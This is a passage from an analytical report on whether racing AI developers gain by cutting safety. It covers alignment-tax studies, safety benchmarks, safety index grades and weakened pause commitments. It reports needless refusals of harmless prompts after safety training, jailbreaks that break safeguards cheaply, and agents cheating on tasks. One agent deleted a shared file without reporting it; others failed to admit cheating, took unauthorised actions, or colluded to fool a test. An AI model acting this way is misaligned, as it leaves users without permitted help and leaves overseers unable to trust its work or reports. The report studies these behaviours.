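A project with a caution of 0.4 beats both the careless project and the very cautious one, so competition favours caution only up to the point where it stops adding speed. If speed alone mattered, careless projects would become more careful and cautious ones less so until they all reached 0.4, where the risk is still 60%. Raising caution to 0.6 would cut the risk by a third and reduce speed by only about 3%, but a developer in a close race may feel unable to give up that speed.

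A race can still favor the least cautious developer when some safety work speeds up development. Suppose three rivals have caution levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, all above the level at which development is fastest. The rival at 0.5 is then the fastest of the three. Refuting the claim that carelessness wins therefore requires showing both that some safety work increases speed and that at least one rival is doing less of it than would maximize its speed.

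Better safety methods can raise the level of caution at which a project is fastest. If the benefit term rises from 0.8*s* to 1.2*s*, the fastest project has a caution of 0.6. In this case, better methods make the winner more careful, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

### What safety training costs a model

Among the kinds of safety work that also help developers build better products, training models to follow instructions has the longest history. *Alignment Tax*, a short explainer, recounts that the first models trained this way did worse on a handful of academic tests but became far more useful. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* points out that the major labs all use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique from alignment research that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

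*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a more recent example, OpenAI's safe-completion training. Earlier training taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. The newer method rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones according to how much harm they could do, so a model can answer the harmless part of a risky question. OpenAI found that GPT-5, which was trained this way, was more helpful than its predecessor o3 and safer on requests that could serve either harmful or harmless purposes. GPT-5 differed from o3 in other ways too, but the newer method also did better in controlled experiments.

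Other safety training makes models worse at their work, a loss known as the alignment tax or safety tax. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it on a model that had already learned to reason at length. They trained copies on 1,000 harmful questions, paired either with long reasoning before a refusal or with a blunt refusal:

| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful questions that got harmful answers |
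|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 41% | 17% |
| After reasoning training | 63% | 60% |
| With safety training, long reasoning | 56% | 31% |
| With safety training, blunt refusals | 32% | 1% |

Training on the blunt refusals lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the developer would have lost performance rather than time. The loss also varied between models. The long-reasoning examples took only 1 point off another model's score on a science test, but took 8 points off a third model's score without making it any safer.

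Newer methods have nearly removed this loss. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on safety and reasoning together, using each batch of examples to calculate small changes to the model's internal numbers. If the safety change would undo some of the reasoning change, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety change. For example, if reasoning training would raise one number, while safety training would lower that number by 1 and raise another by 2, the method drops the decrease and keeps the increase of 2.

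In a model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), the average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3 out of 100, and general ability rose from 73.4 to 73.8. General ability rose by 1.5 points in a smaller model and fell by 0.7 in a medium-sized one. A 671-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points on a knowledge test. These results don't fit the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that smaller models lose more ability when made safer.

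But safety training also led to needless refusals. Before the training, the medium-sized model refused about 5% of harmless prompts chosen to resemble dangerous ones, and afterwards it refused 48%. The high safety scores that Sun and colleagues report for this model match the version that refused 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced these refusals to 22% but also lowered the safety score by 3 points.

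Surveys differ on whether to treat a tax as unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes inevitable loss in its definition of the tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss, which fits the evidence better. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), the same increase in alignment lowered one model's maths score from 82 to 66 and another's only from 57 to 55, while both became more truthful.

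### What customers reward

Customers have good reason to want a reliable model, but they also notice safeguards that get in their way. In September 2026 Anthropic updated its models after customers complained about frequent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company said its safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity sessions about 60% less often. OpenAI warned that safeguards on its forthcoming Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work.

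Fewer interruptions need not mean less safety if a model is good at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often three Claude models declined to engage with biological sequences:

| Model | Declined toxins | Declined harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 rejected nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but far fewer harmless sequences. A developer that improves a model's ability to distinguish the two can keep most of the protection and lose fewer customers. Running costs can also fall. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's filters against misuse, and the version built for everyday use resisted attacks best and used computing power most efficiently.

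None of this shows that customers will pay extra for safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether safer models do better work. It compared about 20 models on 40 simulated retail tasks. Models with more general knowledge completed more tasks (correlation 0.60). After the researchers adjusted for knowledge, none of three safety scores detectably predicted success. The study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It would also miss any harm to performance that came from safety training reducing a model's knowledge, because the analysis adjusts for knowledge.

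### Repairs, tests and recruits

Preventing a fault can take less work than repairing it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed texts about dangerous uses of biology from the training data of language models. The models' general abilities did not suffer, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. This resistance matters most to developers that publish their models for anyone to download, since they can't recall them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual words or word fragments worked better than removing whole documents, was inexpensive, and became more effective as models grew. These studies show that filtering can protect models with little sacrifice, but they don't show that it makes developers faster.

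Safety work is more likely to speed up a developer that uses AI systems for its own work. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its models write a growing proportion of its code and carry out more of its research. The company says misbehaving models could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of their successors, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A lab that relies on AI systems for research therefore has a selfish reason to make them trustworthy, though nobody seems to have measured how much time this saves.

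Better tests can improve training as well as check its results. Sun and colleagues graded their models separately on recognising danger, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful advice, instead of giving one overall safety grade. When they removed the consistency grade, the medium-sized model's score for safe reasoning fell from 78 to 48 and its coding score fell from 34 to 30. Removing the grade for recognising danger also made the model much less safe, but raised its coding score by about a point. The finer grades clearly improved safety, but their effect on ability was small and mixed.

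A bad test can mislead a developer. In the R-Judge test, models decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. A company that trained its models to improve this score could end up with one that constantly raises false alarms.

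The evidence on recruitment is anecdotal. A careful lab might attract talented researchers who would refuse to work for a reckless one, and might lose them if it became less careful. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic and the AI employees' petition show that some staff care strongly about safety. But Coxon also criticised OpenAI, and a researcher who thinks every leading lab is irresponsible may leave the industry instead of joining the most careful one. Without figures on hiring and resignations, no one can tell whether a lab gains or loses talent overall by being cautious.

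### When a safety score measures capability

A developer can also raise some safety scores without doing any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

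| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

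For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 68% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Companies could therefore present a stronger model as a safer one, which the paper calls safetywashing.

This weakens some of the evidence for complementarity. If a lab's model ranks first in both capability and truthfulness, the lab's caution may not have contributed to either result. But since some properties improve with capability anyway, careless developers gain an advantage only by skipping work on problems that persist or worsen as models improve, such as flattery and dangerous knowledge.

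Later studies have confirmed that more capable models are not always safer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured accuracy separately from honesty, meaning whether a model states what it believes when under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that models that were better at following instructions generally behaved more safely on long computer tasks.

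Such patterns are unreliable in small samples. Wang and colleagues first tested 21 models and found that more knowledgeable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. With 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, too uncertain to show that safety changed with knowledge. Models from different companies could also have similar knowledge but different safety scores. This is some evidence that developers' choices affect safety, although each company contributed only a few models.

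### The caution that doesn't pay

Customers can reward a developer only for preventing failures they notice. Suppose a fault causes serious harm in one task out of ten million. A customer who runs 10,000 tasks a year has a 0.1% chance of encountering it that year, so has little reason to pay to have it fixed. The developer, whose models might run a billion tasks, would expect about 100 cases and could have reason to fix it. But neither can learn from current use about a disaster that only a future, more powerful system could cause.

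Training may also change a model's visible behavior more than what underlies it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites an argument that safety training often hides abilities rather than removing them. *EvalSafetyGap* finds evidence for this in selected models but not for a general rule. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data partly addresses the problem, because the model never learns what safety training would otherwise have to hide. But filtering doesn't address a model that conceals its own aims. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

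Even a developer that foresees a catastrophe may not bear all the losses, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Other people bear the rest. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Some forms of caution lie beyond the peak of the curve because they cost a developer money almost by definition. OpenAI said it would at first offer Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities only to trusted testers, which postpones sales to everyone else. A developer that refuses a contract loses the revenue from it, and Anthropic expects its dispute with the Pentagon to make some private customers hesitate too. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit revenue.

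A company can choose to go beyond the peak anyway. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the company's legal form requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI.

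### When cutting safety is a bad bet

Some writers want researchers to concentrate on safety methods that also make AI more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that developers seeking the most capable AI would adopt such methods out of self-interest. AE Studio compares them to the design of the F-16 fighter, which spread because it won battles, not because air forces shared its designers' theories. If this worked, careless labs would adopt the methods too, so no lab would gain a lasting advantage, but the whole field would become safer.

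Developers may have reason to keep costly precautions as well. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post from 2018, considers a project that can move resources from safety to speed when its rival's plans are fixed. A small shift is worthwhile only if

(% fall in the project's chance of being safe) / (% rise in its chance of winning) < share of value lost if the rival wins

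If both projects are equally safe, the right-hand side is the enmity. Suppose the enmity is 0.5, and each project has an 80% chance of being safe and a 50% chance of winning. A cut that lowers safety to 79.2% and raises the chance of winning to 52.5% is worthwhile, because it gives up 1% of safety for a 5% better chance of winning, a ratio of 0.2. If the same gain required lowering safety to 72%, the ratio would be 2, and the project should refuse at any enmity up to 1. Below the peak of the speed curve, a cut would reduce both the chance of being safe and the chance of winning, so even a project that hated its rival would have no reason to make it.

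The rule is less reassuring when the rival is reckless, because even a project with no selfish motive may then cut its safety part of the way towards the rival's level. The post considers a project that values a rival's safe victory as highly as its own, and whose safety falls and chance of winning rises steadily as it moves towards the rival's approach. According to a commenter's correction, such a project should cut safety if its chance of winning is below 25%. For example, suppose the project has a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of being safe, against a rival with a 30% chance of being safe. If it cuts its own safety to 67.5%, its chance of winning rises to 25%, and the overall chance of a safe outcome rises from 36% to about 39%.

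Another commenter thought most of the pressure comes from rewards during the race, since each stronger model brings in money and staff for the next. On the speed curve, a project with a caution of 0.6 is about 3% slower than one at 0.4. If each round's resources grew in proportion to speed, this gap would compound, and after ten rounds the more careful project would have about 70% of its rival's resources.

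## Which developers led the frontier from 2023 to 2026, and how careful they were

If carelessness helps developers win, the companies with the best models should be less cautious than their competitors at the time. Independent testers have ranked models since 2023, so it is fairly easy to tell who was ahead. Caution is harder to observe because outsiders don't know how much time or performance a company gave up for safety, so researchers grade companies' stated practices or test how their models behave.

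By both methods, the two leading companies in late 2026 look more careful than most of their competitors. The earlier record is more mixed and includes some releases that helped their developers compete despite little safety work.

### Leaders and grades by year

The longest-running ranking is Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it from May 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. OpenAI and Google then alternated in the lead. In February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 reached first place, but Google passed it within weeks and led for most of the year.

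Nobody graded the companies' safety in 2023. Even in November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that nothing made developers run the same safety tests. They cited a finding that only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. When Britain's AI safety institute tested five models, it didn't disclose which ones.

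The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, began publishing a safety report card in late 2024. *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition. The table lists the index's grades beside the capability rankings. The 2025 grades come from the December edition, and the 2026 leaders come from a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

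| Year | Developers that led | Their safety grades | Highest grade that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | None published | None published |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | D+, C, D+ | Anthropic, C |
| 2025 | xAI, Google, OpenAI | D, C, C+ | Anthropic and OpenAI, C+ |
| 2026, from July | Anthropic | C+ | Anthropic, C+ |

In 2024 the three developers that led also had the three highest grades of the six companies assessed. In 2025 xAI led briefly with a D, which ranked fourth of eight. Anthropic had the highest grade in 2024 and shared it in 2025, but it was seldom first on Arena in either year. Caution may have held it back, but it was also younger and poorer than Google, and Arena's voters reward pleasing answers more than the programming skill Anthropic concentrated on.

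OpenAI's lead in 2023 shows that a developer can delay a release for months and still lead if it is far enough ahead. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer. Bostrom's example of a damaging delay was also six months, but OpenAI kept first place for a year after the release.

### The two orders in 2026

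For the Summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The highest possible score is 4.3. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into a capability score. The table gives each company's highest known score from October or November 2026.

| Company | Safety score | Safety grade | Capability score |
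|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 65 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 60 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Between 36 and 50 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No higher than 50 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No higher than 50 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No higher than 50 |

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the top score, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the next two. The limit of 50 follows from the October ranking (Artificial Analysis, 2026), where Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google was sixth with 50 points. Meta's lower limit is the score of its cheap Muse Ember model.

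The same three companies lead the capability and safety lists, in the same order. If capability and safety grades were unrelated, the same three would fill the top places one time in 84, and in the same order one time in 504. For the six companies whose capability can be ranked, the two orders match except that Z.ai and DeepSeek tie on capability. The selection effect alone would produce the reverse order.

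The safety evidence is several months older than these capability scores, but Anthropic was also ahead closer to the date of that evidence. Its Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* in July. In September, its Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher than OpenAI's new flagship, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

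The order of the top two depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. The paper found Astra weak at software engineering and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

Anthropic's 3-point lead is also small when measured in time. OpenAI's flagship gained 5 points in about 11 weeks, from early September to mid-November, and at that pace 3 points takes six or seven weeks. Anthropic could not have spent an extra six months on safety and stayed in front unless the work also improved its models or OpenAI had waited too.

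The distance to the less careful companies is harder to judge. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 12 points behind the leader in October. On the previous version of the same index, the gap between open-weight models and the leader was only 3 points, which made the trailing companies look as if they had almost caught up. The newer version relies more on questions that developers can't see in advance, which may explain part of the change.

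### What the safety grades reward

A company can score well on the index by publishing documents. One of the six areas is information sharing, and others depend heavily on whether a company has published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also have the five highest scores, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

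The order stays almost the same without the information-sharing grades. Averaging each company's letter grades in the other five areas keeps the top four in the same places, with averages of about 2.4, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0. The only change is that Alibaba moves ahead of Z.ai.

The "current harms" area relies less on companies' own policies because it includes outside benchmarks and a record of serious incidents. Anthropic still comes first there with a B-, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie for second with a C. Z.ai and Alibaba get a C-, well above Meta's D-. The leaders therefore stay ahead on this evidence, but the companies below them rank in a different order.

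A more basic doubt is whether companies give anything up by adopting good policies, since a company can publish a framework that never delays a product. The Future of Life Institute itself found that public statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from commercial conduct, which made commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its reviewers also have their own views about what matters. They include Stuart Russell, a prominent critic of the race, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the formal models of AI races.

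The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. That distinction doesn't matter for the selection effect, because a safeguard that slows a developer down does so whether the developer chose it or a government required it.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, rose for Meta, and stayed the same for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Mistral was new to the index. A race to the bottom could explain the lower grades, and the leading American companies also weakened earlier promises to pause. But the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, which may explain part of the fall.

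### How the models behave

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what a company chooses to publish. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

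That result fits the index for three of the companies but not for Google, which has the third-highest safety score. A company can have a detailed framework and still release a model with weak safeguards.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means satisfying the scoring system without doing the job properly, or crossing a boundary along the way. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. These are some of the results across 25 scenarios:

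| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several, including Z.ai | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

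OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but far too small to explain the gap between that model and Grok 4.7.

Cheating rates can vary as much within a company as between companies. Google's results range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider spread than the gap between OpenAI's best model and xAI's. Claude Opus 5, the most capable model in July, cheated more than three times as often as its successor. A single test is therefore poor evidence of how careful a company is in general.

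Customers also notice cheating, so a developer has a commercial reason to remove it. Safeguards against weapons misuse are a better test of whether a developer will accept a commercial loss for safety, because they also turn away some legitimate users. Gray Swan found a smaller difference in the same direction on these safeguards. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. The rates for chemical weapons were 1.4% and 5.7%.

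The ranking changed again when Gray Swan tested agents by hiding hostile instructions in material they had to read. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Arena has also begun testing safety. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations. On average, the models carried out about 15% of them. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model on the October index, had the second-lowest rate at 8.4%. Arena has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini this way.

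Publishing a model's weights affects such comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that its new safety index tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without any outside filters. This fairly reflects what an attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But an open-weight developer may score badly because of how it distributes its model, even if it trained the model carefully.

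### Three companies with low grades and no lead

Of the three companies that failed the safety index, xAI is the best test of the selection effect. It had plenty of money and chips, and had built one of the world's largest AI computing centres in Memphis in 2024. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Its safety ranking fell from fourth to seventh between December and July. If neglecting safety gave a developer a large advantage, xAI should have benefited, but in October none of its models was among the six most capable.

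Any time xAI saved by being careless wasn't enough to keep it level with three more careful rivals. That doesn't prove caution takes no extra time, since xAI may have saved time through carelessness and then lost it through weaker research or management.

DeepSeek is a less informative case. It has published no safety framework and scored 32 for capability, less than half of Anthropic's 65. But American export controls restrict its access to the best chips, so it would probably trail no matter what it did about safety. The same is true of Z.ai and Alibaba.

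Mistral, the leading European developer, came last with a score of 0.33. The institute says Mistral's leaders downplay and sometimes dismiss the risks of frontier AI. The company has never led the main capability rankings, but it also has far less money than the American companies. Like DeepSeek's, its record shows only that carelessness can't make up for a large shortage of resources.

### Releases that gained ground

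The best evidence for the selection effect comes from just before 2023. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it didn't want to speed up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Anthropic released Claude the following March, on the same day as GPT-4. Anthropic's restraint gave OpenAI a lead with the public that lasted for years, even though Anthropic later overtook it on capability.

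OpenAI also hurried GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that the company compressed its safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. The model immediately took first place on Arena, but OpenAI's previous model was already there, so the haste protected an existing lead.

In 2025 two developers with low safety grades gained ground quickly. In January DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price. Researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them. In July xAI launched Grok 4 without the usual safety report, a day after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index for about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5.

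xAI's release of Grok 4 is the clearest example in these years of a careless developer taking the lead. xAI gained little lasting benefit from its month in front because the race continued. Such a short lead would matter much more if the first system past some threshold gave its owner a permanent advantage, because whoever happened to be ahead at that moment would win.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 counts against the argument. Its Mythos system could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, sometimes for under $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to it and released a version with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5, in June. The American government then suspended even that version for a time on national security grounds. In July Anthropic still had the most capable public models despite holding back its strongest system, perhaps because OpenAI also faced government restrictions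 on its newest model.

### Why the agreement proves less than it seems to

The two lists agree closely, but they cover only nine companies, which fall into a few groups with similar resources. Three rich American developers are at the top, and three Chinese companies with limited access to chips are in the lower half. Much of the agreement may come from the gap in resources between these groups, so the lists are much weaker evidence about whether caution slows developers down than nine independent tests would be.

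Money can produce the same pattern, because it pays for both safety staff and computing power. Like the careful project with a head start in the earlier example, a rich developer could stay in front even though its caution slowed it down. A careful developer would then lead the capability rankings while the selection effect still worked against it.

Detecting that hidden disadvantage requires comparing developers with similar resources. Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest match, but it isn't clear which is more cautious. Anthropic has the higher overall grade, while OpenAI leads on risk assessment and its newest models cheat less. The companies are too close in both caution and capability for the comparison to show whether one trait affects the other. Comparing either company with xAI is more informative, and it provides evidence against a large selection effect.

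Being ahead may also make a developer more careful. Several of the index's indicators measure whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, which matters most when the models are strong enough to have them. Leaders also attract more attention from governments, journalists and customers. If a careless company took the lead and improved its practices under this pressure, a later index would rate it as careful, even though carelessness had helped it get ahead. Two sets of grades a year are too few to rule this out, but xAI's grade got worse after its brief periods in the lead in 2025, which doesn't fit this explanation.

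Public rankings leave out whatever companies keep private. A developer that delays a release for safety testing looks less capable than it is, so the rankings probably understate the position of cautious companies. The rankings also don't show how a company handles its internal systems, where it may be taking risks that no outside test can detect.

The leaders still had safety problems. The highest overall grade in 2026 was a C+, and no company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe or loss of control. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described another British evaluation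 in which agents built on the two leaders' models took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI had the second-highest safety score, yet in its break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool a test.

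## How the leading developers loosened their own safety commitments

These companies' safety frameworks are a good place to look for a race to the bottom, because each version is dated. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the latest rewrite. The leading developers now promise less than they used to about when they would stop, and Anthropic has given competition as its reason. It is harder to tell whether they have also become less careful in practice.

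### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could cause severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. In April 2025, the company added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

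How far OpenAI could relax under the condition about overall risk depends on how the developers' risks combine. In Polborn's model, where one critical level applies to everyone, a developer that relaxes to its rival's level adds no danger. OpenAI could then relax almost to the level of a careless rival. If each system can cause a disaster independently, relaxing does add danger, and the condition would allow only trivial adjustments. OpenAI itself decides which case is closer to the truth.

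Only a rival's release can trigger the clause. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation voluntary. The same revision made other rules stricter. OpenAI had previously reported on what its models could do, and it now promised to report on its safeguards too.

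### Anthropic's narrower promise to delay

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The October 2024 version kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix explains how its conduct will depend on its competitors:

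| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

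The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. The pressure to cut corners should be greatest in that situation, which resembles Anthropic's in 2026. The promise for a company in the lead follows the logic of the 2013 model with public information, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could make AI progress twice as fast as between 2018 and 2024. That level may be close. In November 2026 the research group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), though this is not quite the measure the promises use.

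Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem. Under its old policy, the company promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but the danger to society depends on every developer. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

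This is the clearest evidence of a race to the bottom in any of the frameworks, because a leading developer weakened a promise and cited its rivals' behaviour as the reason. It made the change in anticipation, saying that less careful developers had not yet put it in that position.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word. He adds that other companies may ask why they should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that AI companies spent years stalling regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

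In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It already had that freedom, and the clarification did not restore its former obligation to pause.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the panel's judgement

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks in general.

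The institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", but also credited it with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of AI inside the company. Meta's overall grade rose, partly because it had published a more detailed framework. A company can thus publish a longer and more thorough document while weakening its promise to stop. But without the old and new wording to compare, the panel's finding is weaker evidence of why Google DeepMind and Meta changed their commitments than Anthropic's own explanation is of why Anthropic did.

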